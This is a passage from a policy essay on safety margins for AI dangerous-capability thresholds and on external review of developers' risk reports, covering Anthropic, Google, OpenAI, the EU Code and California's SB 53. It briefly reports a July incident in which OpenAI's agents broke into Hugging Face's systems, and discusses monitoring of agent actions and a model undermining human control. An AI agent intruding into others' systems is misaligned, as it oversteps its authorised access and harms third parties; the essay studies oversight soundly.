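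Together these factors come to 1.3 × 1.5 × 1.4 = 2.73. If danger begins at 5 times overall uplift, the trigger should be set at 5 ÷ 2.73, or about 1.8 times. A model that scores just under this could have a true uplift of 2.6 times because of measurement error, and 3.8 times with better elicitation. Its successor could be close to 5 times before anyone tests again.

The next table applies two triggers to the earlier series, in which each release is 1.3 times as useful as the one before. It shows which release trips each trigger and that release's true uplift. In the last column, the tests understate uplift by a factor of 2.1 (1.5 × 1.4).

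| Trigger | Tests are accurate | Tests understate uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | third release (2.2 times) | sixth release (4.8 times) |
| 5 times | seventh release (6.3 times) | ninth release (10.6 times) |

In both cases, the developer using the margin acts before a model reaches the danger level. Without the margin, the developer may release two dangerous models before a third reaches the trigger. But if the tests are accurate, a developer using the margin adds safeguards four releases early, or eight months early if a new model comes out every two months.

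The growth factor depends on how often the developer assesses its models. If two releases can come out between assessments, the factor rises to 1.69 and the trigger falls to 1.4. If safeguards aren't ready, the factor also has to cover the time needed to build them.

The elicitation factor is the hardest to estimate, because nobody knows what the testers failed to find. A developer can give the model more time and computing power and see whether its score keeps rising. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a post on LessWrong, agrees with Anthropic that this 2026 model probably fell short of CB-2. But it estimates that on one automated biology task, human participants had two to ten times the model's resources. It asks Anthropic to raise the model's computing budget, show how the score changes as the budget grows, or justify the current limit. If the score levels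 off, a small factor may be enough. If the score is still rising at the largest budget tested, a factor of 1.5 may be too low.

Multiplying the factors for elicitation shortfall and measurement error is safer than treating them as independent random errors, because elicitation errs mostly in one direction. Testers miss abilities more easily than they find ones the model lacks. Critics could object that multiplying assumes everything goes wrong at once. If the two errors were independent and random, a joint allowance of 1.7 would be enough instead of 2.1, and the trigger could rise to 2.3.

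For a program with a high starting chance of success, the developer should apply the margin to the odds, as with the running total.

### Why margins on each component are not enough

Adding a small margin to each component score can still miss a dangerous combined uplift. Suppose a developer's tests show an uplift of 1.2 times at each of five stages, and each stage has a trigger of 1.5. The developer adds 10% to every score to allow for error, which raises each to 1.32, so no trigger trips. But five gains of 1.32 multiply to 4.0, and if the total grew 1.3 times before the next assessment, it would reach 5.2, past the danger level. A composite trigger of 1.8 would trip for this model, because even the unadjusted scores multiply to 2.5.

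To keep the total below 1.8 with component triggers alone, the developer would have to set each trigger at about 1.13, a gain too small for current tests to detect reliably.

The developer can't multiply the five component margins together either. If each stage has an independent measurement error of up to 1.4 times, the errors partly cancel, and the total needs an allowance of about 2.1, not 1.4⁵ = 5.4. Weak elicitation is different because it probably affects every stage. If the tests understate each stage by a factor of 1.1, they understate the total by a factor of about 1.6. The right margin therefore depends on which errors the stages share, and a reviewer can't see that by looking at one stage at a time.

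### Anthropic's six-times buffer

In its first policy, from September 2023, Anthropic aimed to design tests that would trigger at a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous, and to retest after every fourfold increase. In the worst case, a model's effective compute would be just short of the trigger at one assessment and grow fourfold before the next, leaving it a factor of 1.5 below the danger level. At the growth rate Anthropic later estimated, about 35-fold a year, the full sixfold margin equaled about six months of progress and the remaining factor of 1.5 about six weeks.

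If a model reached a trigger before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training and analyse the risk. If the model had already passed the danger level, the company would lock down access to the model's weights and consider deleting them.

In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had not explicitly designed its evaluations in one domain to establish the safety buffer. It could not confidently predict a buffer's size with its methods, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. It considered the risk minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but said it might need quantitative predictions later.

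Part of the difficulty was that the margin was measured in effective compute. Anthropic could estimate how much it had added, but it would also have needed to know how much uplift a sixfold increase brings. That uplift could differ between weapons work and programming, and a model could gain most of the dangerous ability near the end of the sixfold range.

Changes in testing practice also affect the margin. In the same review, Anthropic admitted that some tests had lacked basic elicitation methods, such as letting the model reason step by step, and it lengthened the interval between assessments from three months to six. If uplift grows by a factor of 1.3 every three months, the longer interval raises the growth factor from 1.3 to 1.69. In the example above, better elicitation would have to cut the shortfall from 1.5 to about 1.15 to offset this.

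The thresholds in Anthropic's July 2026 policy have no numerical buffer attached.

### Early-warning levels at Google and in the EU Code

Google's framework, in version 3.1, uses *alert thresholds*, which should warn that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. The margin therefore mainly allows for growth in capability between assessments. Google also tries to test models with the tools and computing power that people are likely to use with them. If progress speeds up, Google may test more often or move the alert thresholds.

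When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close the model is to the critical level, consults internal and external experts, and prepares a response plan, which usually includes safeguards. If Google judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, it may update the alert threshold instead. The update could be a fair correction of a test that was too easy. But the framework gives no values for the alert thresholds, so an outsider can't check whether the margin has shrunk.

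Google's *tracked* levels cover less severe harm and have lighter requirements. Google must assess the remaining risk before release, but it doesn't have to prepare a safety case (a structured argument that the risk is acceptable), as it does for a critical level. For weapons, the tracked level is also an early warning, because a model will probably reach it before the critical one. Google has not set tracked levels for cyberattacks or harmful manipulation.

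The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for improvements after the assessment, weak elicitation, the past accuracy of similar assessments, and safeguards that fail or that attackers get around. Safeguard failures add a factor to the calculation. If a developer believes its filters stop 95% of dangerous requests but they stop only 90%, twice as many get through as it expected. Like Raman and colleagues, the Code leaves the size of the margin to the developer's judgement.

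### When a developer cannot rule a threshold out

A developer can also build a margin into its standard of proof by treating a threshold as reached unless it can rule this out. Statistically, this means comparing the threshold with the upper end of the interval around its estimate rather than with the estimate itself.

The next table uses the same growth factor of 1.3 and elicitation factor of 1.5. The developer wants 95% confidence that true uplift will stay below 5×. The standard errors are on the logarithmic scale.

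| Standard error of the test | Allowance for measurement error | Highest result the developer can clear |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.18 | 2.2 times |
| 0.2 | 1.39 | 1.8 times |
| 0.32 | 1.69 | 1.5 times |
| 0.6 | 2.68 | 0.96 times |

The earlier factor of 1.4 matches the second row. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues matches the third, and reducing its error to 0.2 would have taken about 390 participants instead of 153. In the last row, the test is so imprecise that the developer can't clear even a model that appears to give no help.

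Under this standard, a small trial makes a model harder to clear instead of easier, and a developer that pays for a better test gets a higher trigger.

Google has written the standard into one of its tracked levels. A model reaches that level if it is stealthy enough, and aware enough of its situation, that Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control".

Anthropic's policy at the time set a similar standard. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards without having determined whether the model needed them. The score in the acquisition trial was under the lower cutoff but close enough to it to cause concern. The trial's two cutoffs, 2.8 and 5, differed by a factor of only 1.8, much less than the 2.73 calculated above.

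The decision had drawbacks. Anthropic's new filters used moderately more computing power and sometimes blocked legitimate questions, and its security program involved more than 100 controls. The company could have cited the trial result and released Opus 4 with ordinary safeguards, which would have been cheaper in the short term. But it gained practice with the new safeguards before it was sure it needed them, and it could still remove them if further tests showed they were unnecessary.

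OpenAI did something similar for cybersecurity. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced on 7 August 2026 that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached its Critical level. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* points out that this was a preliminary assessment, not a classification. OpenAI nevertheless paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent for risky actions.

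On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. Experts had used the model to find unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and turn them into a working attack. OpenAI released Astra two days later with stronger protections, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company's new security standards "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work it covers. OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run for longer. But the threshold was not the only cause. OpenAI said it slowed down because of both Astra's results and a July incident in which its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

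Astra also shows that a developer that tests late can follow the "cannot rule out" standard and still get no advance notice. OpenAI's first public warning came only 25 days before it confirmed the Critical rating, and the model may already have been over the threshold when the company first had doubts. A lower trigger would have given OpenAI time to tighten security before it trained a model this capable, which matters because OpenAI's Critical level requires stronger safeguards during development as well as at release.

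OpenAI could settle its doubts within a month because testers can ask a model to break into a real, isolated system. Nobody can safely run the equivalent test for a biological weapon. A developer that can't rule out that its model has crossed a weapons threshold may therefore have to keep its safeguards for years without learning whether it needed them.

### The costs of a wide margin

A wide margin leads to more false alarms, which can interrupt users' legitimate work. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards could do this even when the work is unrelated to cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that ChatGPT users may be able to review a flagged action and continue, but a task running through OpenAI's API will stop.

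Caution can also delay benefits. Anthropic at first limited its Mythos model to a handful of organisations because it considered existing safeguards insufficient. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic released a public version less than three months later, with restrictions on hacking and sensitive biology. The delay was modest, but other researchers went without the model in the meantime, and the delay could have been much longer if the safeguards had been harder to build.

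The right margin depends on how the burden of safeguards compares with the expected harm from missing a dangerous model. Suppose safeguards impose a loss of 1 unit whether or not the model is dangerous, and prevent an expected loss of 100 if it is. The developer should then add them once it thinks there is more than a 1% chance that the model is dangerous. If the safeguards impose a loss of 20 units, it should wait until the chance is above 20%. The margin should therefore be wider when safeguards are less burdensome. The figures for weapons are unknown, but a loss on the scale of COVID-19 would outweigh the burden of some extra filtering even at a very low probability.

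A wide margin causes a different problem when a developer has several thresholds. Suppose a second, more serious danger begins at 10 times uplift and requires much stronger safeguards. Dividing by the same margin of 2.73 puts its trigger at 3.7, so a model would need the stronger safeguards before it reached the first danger level of 5. If those safeguards don't exist yet, the developer has to stop releasing models above 3.7 or abandon its margin. Anthropic faced this kind of choice before it gave up its fixed commitments.

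Developers also face pressure to shrink a margin once a model has used it up. Under Anthropic's first policy, the company could replace a test that had triggered if it found the test "overly conservative". It first had to confirm that the model was not close to the danger level, and then update its policy before resuming training. Those conditions were useful, but Anthropic would have made these judgements while an expensive training run was paused. Google faces the same pressure because it can update an alert threshold.

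A developer could resist this pressure by publishing the factors behind its margin and reducing a factor only when it has new evidence about it. For example, if a larger trial cut the standard error from 0.32 to 0.2, the trigger could rise from 1.5 to 1.8. As with edits to a threshold's wording, the new trigger should apply only to later models.

SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* warns that a model with dangerous biological capabilities could provoke a "reactive, improvised response" in a field where the danger is harder to measure than in cybersecurity.

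### Intermediate warning levels

Responding in stages is one way to reduce these drawbacks. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, another LessWrong post, proposes keeping thresholds such as CB-2 as red lines and adding warning levels below them. Its main argument is that the burden of proof tends to favour a finding of "not crossed", even if everyone is honest. Showing that a model has crossed CB-2 requires evidence about the whole path to a weapon, which nobody can ethically test, whereas one missing or uncertain step is enough to show that it hasn't.

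The post gives Claude Mythos 5 as an example. Anthropic concluded that the model fell short of CB-2 but added protections anyway. The post objects that Anthropic did this at its own discretion, since no trigger fixed in advance required it. Under the proposal, each warning level would depend on something a developer can measure, such as how long people take to finish a task with the model's help or how often a human has to correct the model's work. The developer would commit in advance to which result requires a response, and would have to justify any decision not to act. The post leaves the specific levels for experts to define.

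The proposal suits programs with one main bottleneck, because a model that removes the bottleneck could trigger a warning before it can do the rest of the work. But its thresholds still cover individual components, so the developer also needs warning levels for total uplift. In its policy on automated research, Anthropic similarly says that earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds with less demanding safeguards may be sensible.

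Any extra levels have to sit below the trigger that the margin requires. In the main example, the developer could respond to a total of 1.4 times with more expert testing and tighter filters on the most dangerous requests, and still apply full safeguards at 1.8. If it applied those lighter measures at 1.8 and put off full safeguards until 3, it would be using the warning level to shrink its margin. The levels also need enough space between them. A model that improves by 1.3 times per release would go from 1.4 to 1.8 in about one release, giving the developer roughly two months to prepare. A larger jump could take the model past both levels at once.

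## What can external review check, and where does it fall short?

Developers choose their own safety margins, run most of their own tests and decide what the results mean. Outsiders can check this work in three ways, which need different kinds of access and catch different failures.

Rerunning the tests catches weak elicitation, scoring mistakes and results from the wrong version of a model, but not creep across dimensions. In the invented case with scores of 4, 5, 4, 3 and 5, a perfect retest would give the same five scores, all below 6.

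To catch that kind of creep, a reviewer has to audit the reasoning from the scores to the verdict. The reviewer can ask what five modest scores indicate together, why one low score should decide the verdict, and what happened to a test that the model passed last time. For this, the reviewer needs documents and honest answers more than access to the model.

To detect creep across releases or a rewritten threshold, a reviewer has to compare today's definitions and baselines with earlier ones. Much of this material is public, and commentators noticed the narrower CB-2 wording by reading two published texts. But the comparison has to go back several years, and a review of one report may only go back to the previous report.

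A reviewer with little time can use the aggregation rule to decide what to retest. Under an "all" rule, the reviewer should start with the lowest score. Under an "any one" rule, the reviewer should start with the highest score because it is closest to the trigger. Under a product rule, the reviewer should first look for errors that affect every score, such as those caused by a small computing budget.

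### METR's review of the February 2026 Risk Report

In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of one section of Anthropic's February Risk Report. In that section, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Claude model, automating research. METR read non-public material, including an internal review of the report and the questions from a staff survey, and discussed it with Anthropic employees. It agreed that the risk was very low but found the evidence in the report inadequate to show this.

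Opus 4.6 had saturated most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, updated to allow for corrections METR expected Anthropic to make, argues that the survey's answer options were too coarse. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest option was "unlikely", which meant a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 45%. METR suggested adding an option for chances below 1%, or letting employees write in any percentage.

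Five of the 16 employees at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR saw no sign that the company had pressed them hard, though it received only summaries of the conversations. Even gentle follow-up is biased if it goes only to people with worrying answers. Suppose a conversation would change one answer in five, whether the first answer was worrying or reassuring. Contacting only the five would leave four worrying answers, but contacting all 16 would leave about six, because about two of the 11 reassuring answers would also change.

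METR also learned that one of the five had never directly said that the model fell short. Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a "no", an error that nobody could have found from the public report. The other fifteen all eventually put the chance below 50%. But even if Anthropic had chosen those fifteen at random, up to 18% of its researchers could have disagreed with them, at 95% confidence.

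Anthropic's argument also had a problem that a bigger survey would not have fixed. Anthropic reasoned that the risk was low because Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research. METR replied that AI systems could do all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people still chose the direction, and that progress might then speed up enormously. This is the familiar problem with an "all" rule, under which one missing ability can hide a large total effect. METR also wanted Anthropic to justify using AI research as an early proxy for dangerous research in other fields. METR thought the assumption was probably right but did not investigate it deeply, because it lacks expertise in weapons and cybersecurity.

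METR accepted the conclusion because of evidence from outside the report. METR's own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 was not capable enough, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field. That public use could not have helped Anthropic decide whether to release the model. It would also be poor evidence about a weapons threshold, since a state program would keep its success secret.

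### Reviewing Claude Mythos 5.1 from public evidence

The reviewers who assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 had access only to what Anthropic had published. Like METR, they agreed with the verdict (here, that the model probably fell short of CB-2) but thought the evidence for it was thin. Anthropic had relied heavily on experts who questioned the model and judged its answers. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part, and only three assessed the model's help with chemical weapons.

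Their estimate that people had far more resources than the model on one biology task came from public prices. Mythos could use a million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes), which cost about $50, whereas a scientist would earn roughly $300 to $750 for two to three hours on the task. The model also had a graphics processor, so comparing only wages and token costs overstates the difference. A tester with access to the model could have rerun the task with more tokens to see whether the score rose.

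The reviewers were most troubled that Anthropic disclosed no independent assessment of the model's chemical and biological abilities, although it had given other organisations a near-final version to test for dangers such as autonomy. At a minimum, they wanted an outside assessor to see all the non-public data behind the verdict and get answers to follow-up questions, an arrangement SecureBio had described in its own review of a recent Anthropic Risk Report.

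A public review of this kind takes few resources and doesn't need the developer's permission. Reviewers can find a weak test or a changed definition, but they have to take the reported results on trust. If Anthropic had miscounted its experts' opinions, as it did the survey answers, these reviewers could not have known.

### Redacted evidence

METR's next major review, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), relied on METR's own analysis of internal data to examine how much AI is speeding up the company's research. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the review estimates that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (interval: 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI is probably responsible for most of the acceleration.

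Anthropic's threshold for automated research also depends on a doubling. Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, who read her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy and thinks the company has already crossed the threshold. The interval is consistent with Anthropic being on either side of it. The result also depends on the comparison period, because the policy's baseline is progress without significant help from AI. If AI was already speeding up the work in 2025, the unaided rate was lower and the true multiple is higher. A developer that treated a threshold as reached unless it could show otherwise would have to treat this one as reached, but Anthropic's policy leaves the determination to the company.

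Outsiders can't settle the dispute, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say which findings depended on the redacted material. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied in a post reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and accepted that the redactions made its work harder to check. But he argued that the details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and that revealing them could help other developers go faster. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including where the company stood relative to its policy.

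McCandlish's reason would apply even more strongly to details of weapons tests. But when a developer redacts the evidence, readers have to trust the reviewer's judgement instead of the developer's, so they need to know who chose the reviewer and on what terms.

### Who decides when a review happens

Neither Anthropic's policy nor the main European and Californian rules give an outside reviewer the final say.

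| | Who chooses the reviewer | When a review is required | Does the finding bind the developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Anthropic, with its trust's approval | In limited cases, or if the trust asks | No |
| EU Code of Practice | The developer | Before release, with exemptions | No, but the AI Office can investigate |
| California's SB 53 | The developer, if it wants a review | Never | No |

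Anthropic's July 2026 policy requires a full external review only if a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and the report omits information that a reasonable outside researcher would need to judge the risk. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, so if it wrongly concludes that one hasn't, the review that might have caught the error is not required. A model that crossed only CB-2 would not require a review.

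Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has also been able to request a review, and the trust must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewer. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the trust did not request a review for the August 2026 report and says it should at least do so next time.

Anthropic has sensible rules about whom it can choose as external reviewers. Reviewers must understand how tests of dangerous abilities can mislead, and their income and reputation must not depend entirely on working with Anthropic and similar companies. The reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. Neither can the people who do the review or their managers, who also can't have close personal relationships with anyone at the company.

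An external reviewer gets the report within a week of Anthropic's board receiving it and has 30 days to comment publicly. The reviewer assesses whether the report contains enough information, whether its reasoning is sound, whether the public redactions are justified, and whether those redactions affect any disagreement. Reviewers are not required to rerun tests or compare a threshold with its earlier wording, though they could raise problems with either. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision, and they don't have to wait for the review.

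A separate outside review checks about once a year whether Anthropic followed its own procedures. Neither kind of review would necessarily catch a failure that the written report left out. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a failure that Anthropic disclosed in August. For eleven months, its filters against biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors gave feedback on its models. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. Before Anthropic found the problem, a reviewer who could inspect the traffic might have noticed that the filters were off, but one who read only Anthropic's description of them would have had no reason to doubt them.

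### What the law adds

The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to requiring an outside test. Signatories must bring in qualified independent evaluators before release, unless the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" or they can't find anyone suitable. To use the second exemption, a company must have searched early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exemption accommodates the shortage of qualified evaluators, but it also makes external review weakest in the fields with the fewest experts. The AI Act separately lets the EU's AI Office carry out its own evaluations and appoint independent experts to help.

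California's SB 53 relies on disclosure. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also report the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved. A company could apparently comply by reporting that it used none. The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so the ban would be hard to enforce against a developer that chose the lowest of several defensible scores.

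*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, supports this general approach, in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence while government bodies check their claims. It says that SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, but that California needs more capacity to evaluate models and must make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

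Two California bills introduced in 2025 dealt with who might carry out external review. SB 813 originally proposed having the state approve private bodies to certify AI systems and giving certified developers some protection in injury lawsuits. This protection would have given developers a reason to seek certification, but also a reason to prefer lenient certifiers. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and let the public report misconduct.

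In a policy framework published in June 2026, Anthropic (2026) also said that governments should legally require frontier developers to test for catastrophic risks, engage external evaluators, disclose the results and answer to the government. Anthropic goes further in its own safety policy, where it says its industry-wide recommendations would probably work best if third parties decided which safety arguments were adequate. Those decisions would bind developers, whereas no outside finding binds Anthropic under its current policy.

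### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started to receive that access. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, the six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues.

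Embedded evaluators could catch gaming that a later review would miss. When a developer replaces a test, an embedded evaluator could see whether the testers found a fault in the old one before or after seeing its score. Embedded evaluators could also keep old scores and track the total across releases, even if the developer did not.

METR also has more freedom to publish than before. When METR reviewed the February report, Anthropic could veto publication of the review but did not, and it made no redactions. METR could tell the public that the review was under way, so people would have noticed if it never appeared. For the November report, which began before the embedded arrangement and is separate from it, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. UA.News says Anthropic has now given up its right to block METR's assessments and can ask for removals only in narrow categories such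 as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to the permanent inspectors that regulators place in large banks. Those inspectors have legal powers, whereas METR is there because Anthropic invited it. Access alone isn't enough either, since supervisors had approved the German banks' risk models that turned out to be biased.

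OpenAI has gone less far. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the company signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz considers the assessors credible and expects their work to be valuable, but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling a different promise, made in the White House accord it signed with five other companies in September. Mowshowitz hopes this first phase will lead to the access Altman pledged.

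### Independence and expertise

Anthropic says its evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. This removes the most obvious conflicts of interest, but a reviewer that wants to keep its access still has a reason to avoid a bitter dispute with the company.

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much the terms of a review can matter. Industrial plants there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) found that these auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants they audited cut pollution.

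An AI regulator could assign and pay reviewers in the same way if it had enough qualified reviewers to choose from. Repeat checks would be harder than they are for chimney emissions, because a second team can't measure how much a model would help a real weapons program. The team could still rerun the developer's tests or independently grade the same expert interviews.

There are few reviewers. METR is working with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so any blind spot it has could affect the assessment of both. People also move between reviewing and developing AI. Of the people who worked on the Carnegie report, one has since joined Anthropic and another OpenAI. This doesn't show that their work was biased, and banning all such links would exclude many of the people who understand the subject.

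For weapons thresholds, external reviewers' access doesn't match their expertise. METR has the deepest access at Anthropic but says it lacks expertise in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. SecureBio specialises in biology but, according to UA.News, is in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, where evaluators do narrow reviews and need the company's permission to publish. Anthropic could give SecureBio deeper access, or METR could add biologists to its embedded team.

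Anthropic also allows itself to divide a report among reviewers by expertise. That makes sense for separate dangers such as sabotage and biological weapons. But if Anthropic divided the stages of weapons work among reviewers, nobody would check the total, as in the invented case.

### Short reviews and classified facts

Thorough reviews take longer than Anthropic's 30-day window. METR formally started work on the February report on 6 March and published its review on 8 May, nine weeks later. By then Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover. A developer could shorten the delay by giving reviewers evidence as it becomes available, instead of waiting for a finished report. Embedded evaluators should make this easier.

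Even with more time, private reviewers could not learn what they need to know about state weapons programs. In the earlier example of help at four stages, the program's chance of finishing was 12% without a bottleneck at the fifth stage and only 0.24% with one. Intelligence agencies may know which figure is closer to the truth. A government team with security clearance could use that knowledge but might be unable to publish its reasons. Anthropic may also withhold from external reviewers anything the law forbids it to share.

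A reviewer without clearance can still publish a conditional finding, for example that the model reaches the threshold unless production remains a serious bottleneck. The developer would then have to say whether it relied on that assumption when it concluded that the model was below the threshold. A government team could check the assumption without disclosing how it knew.
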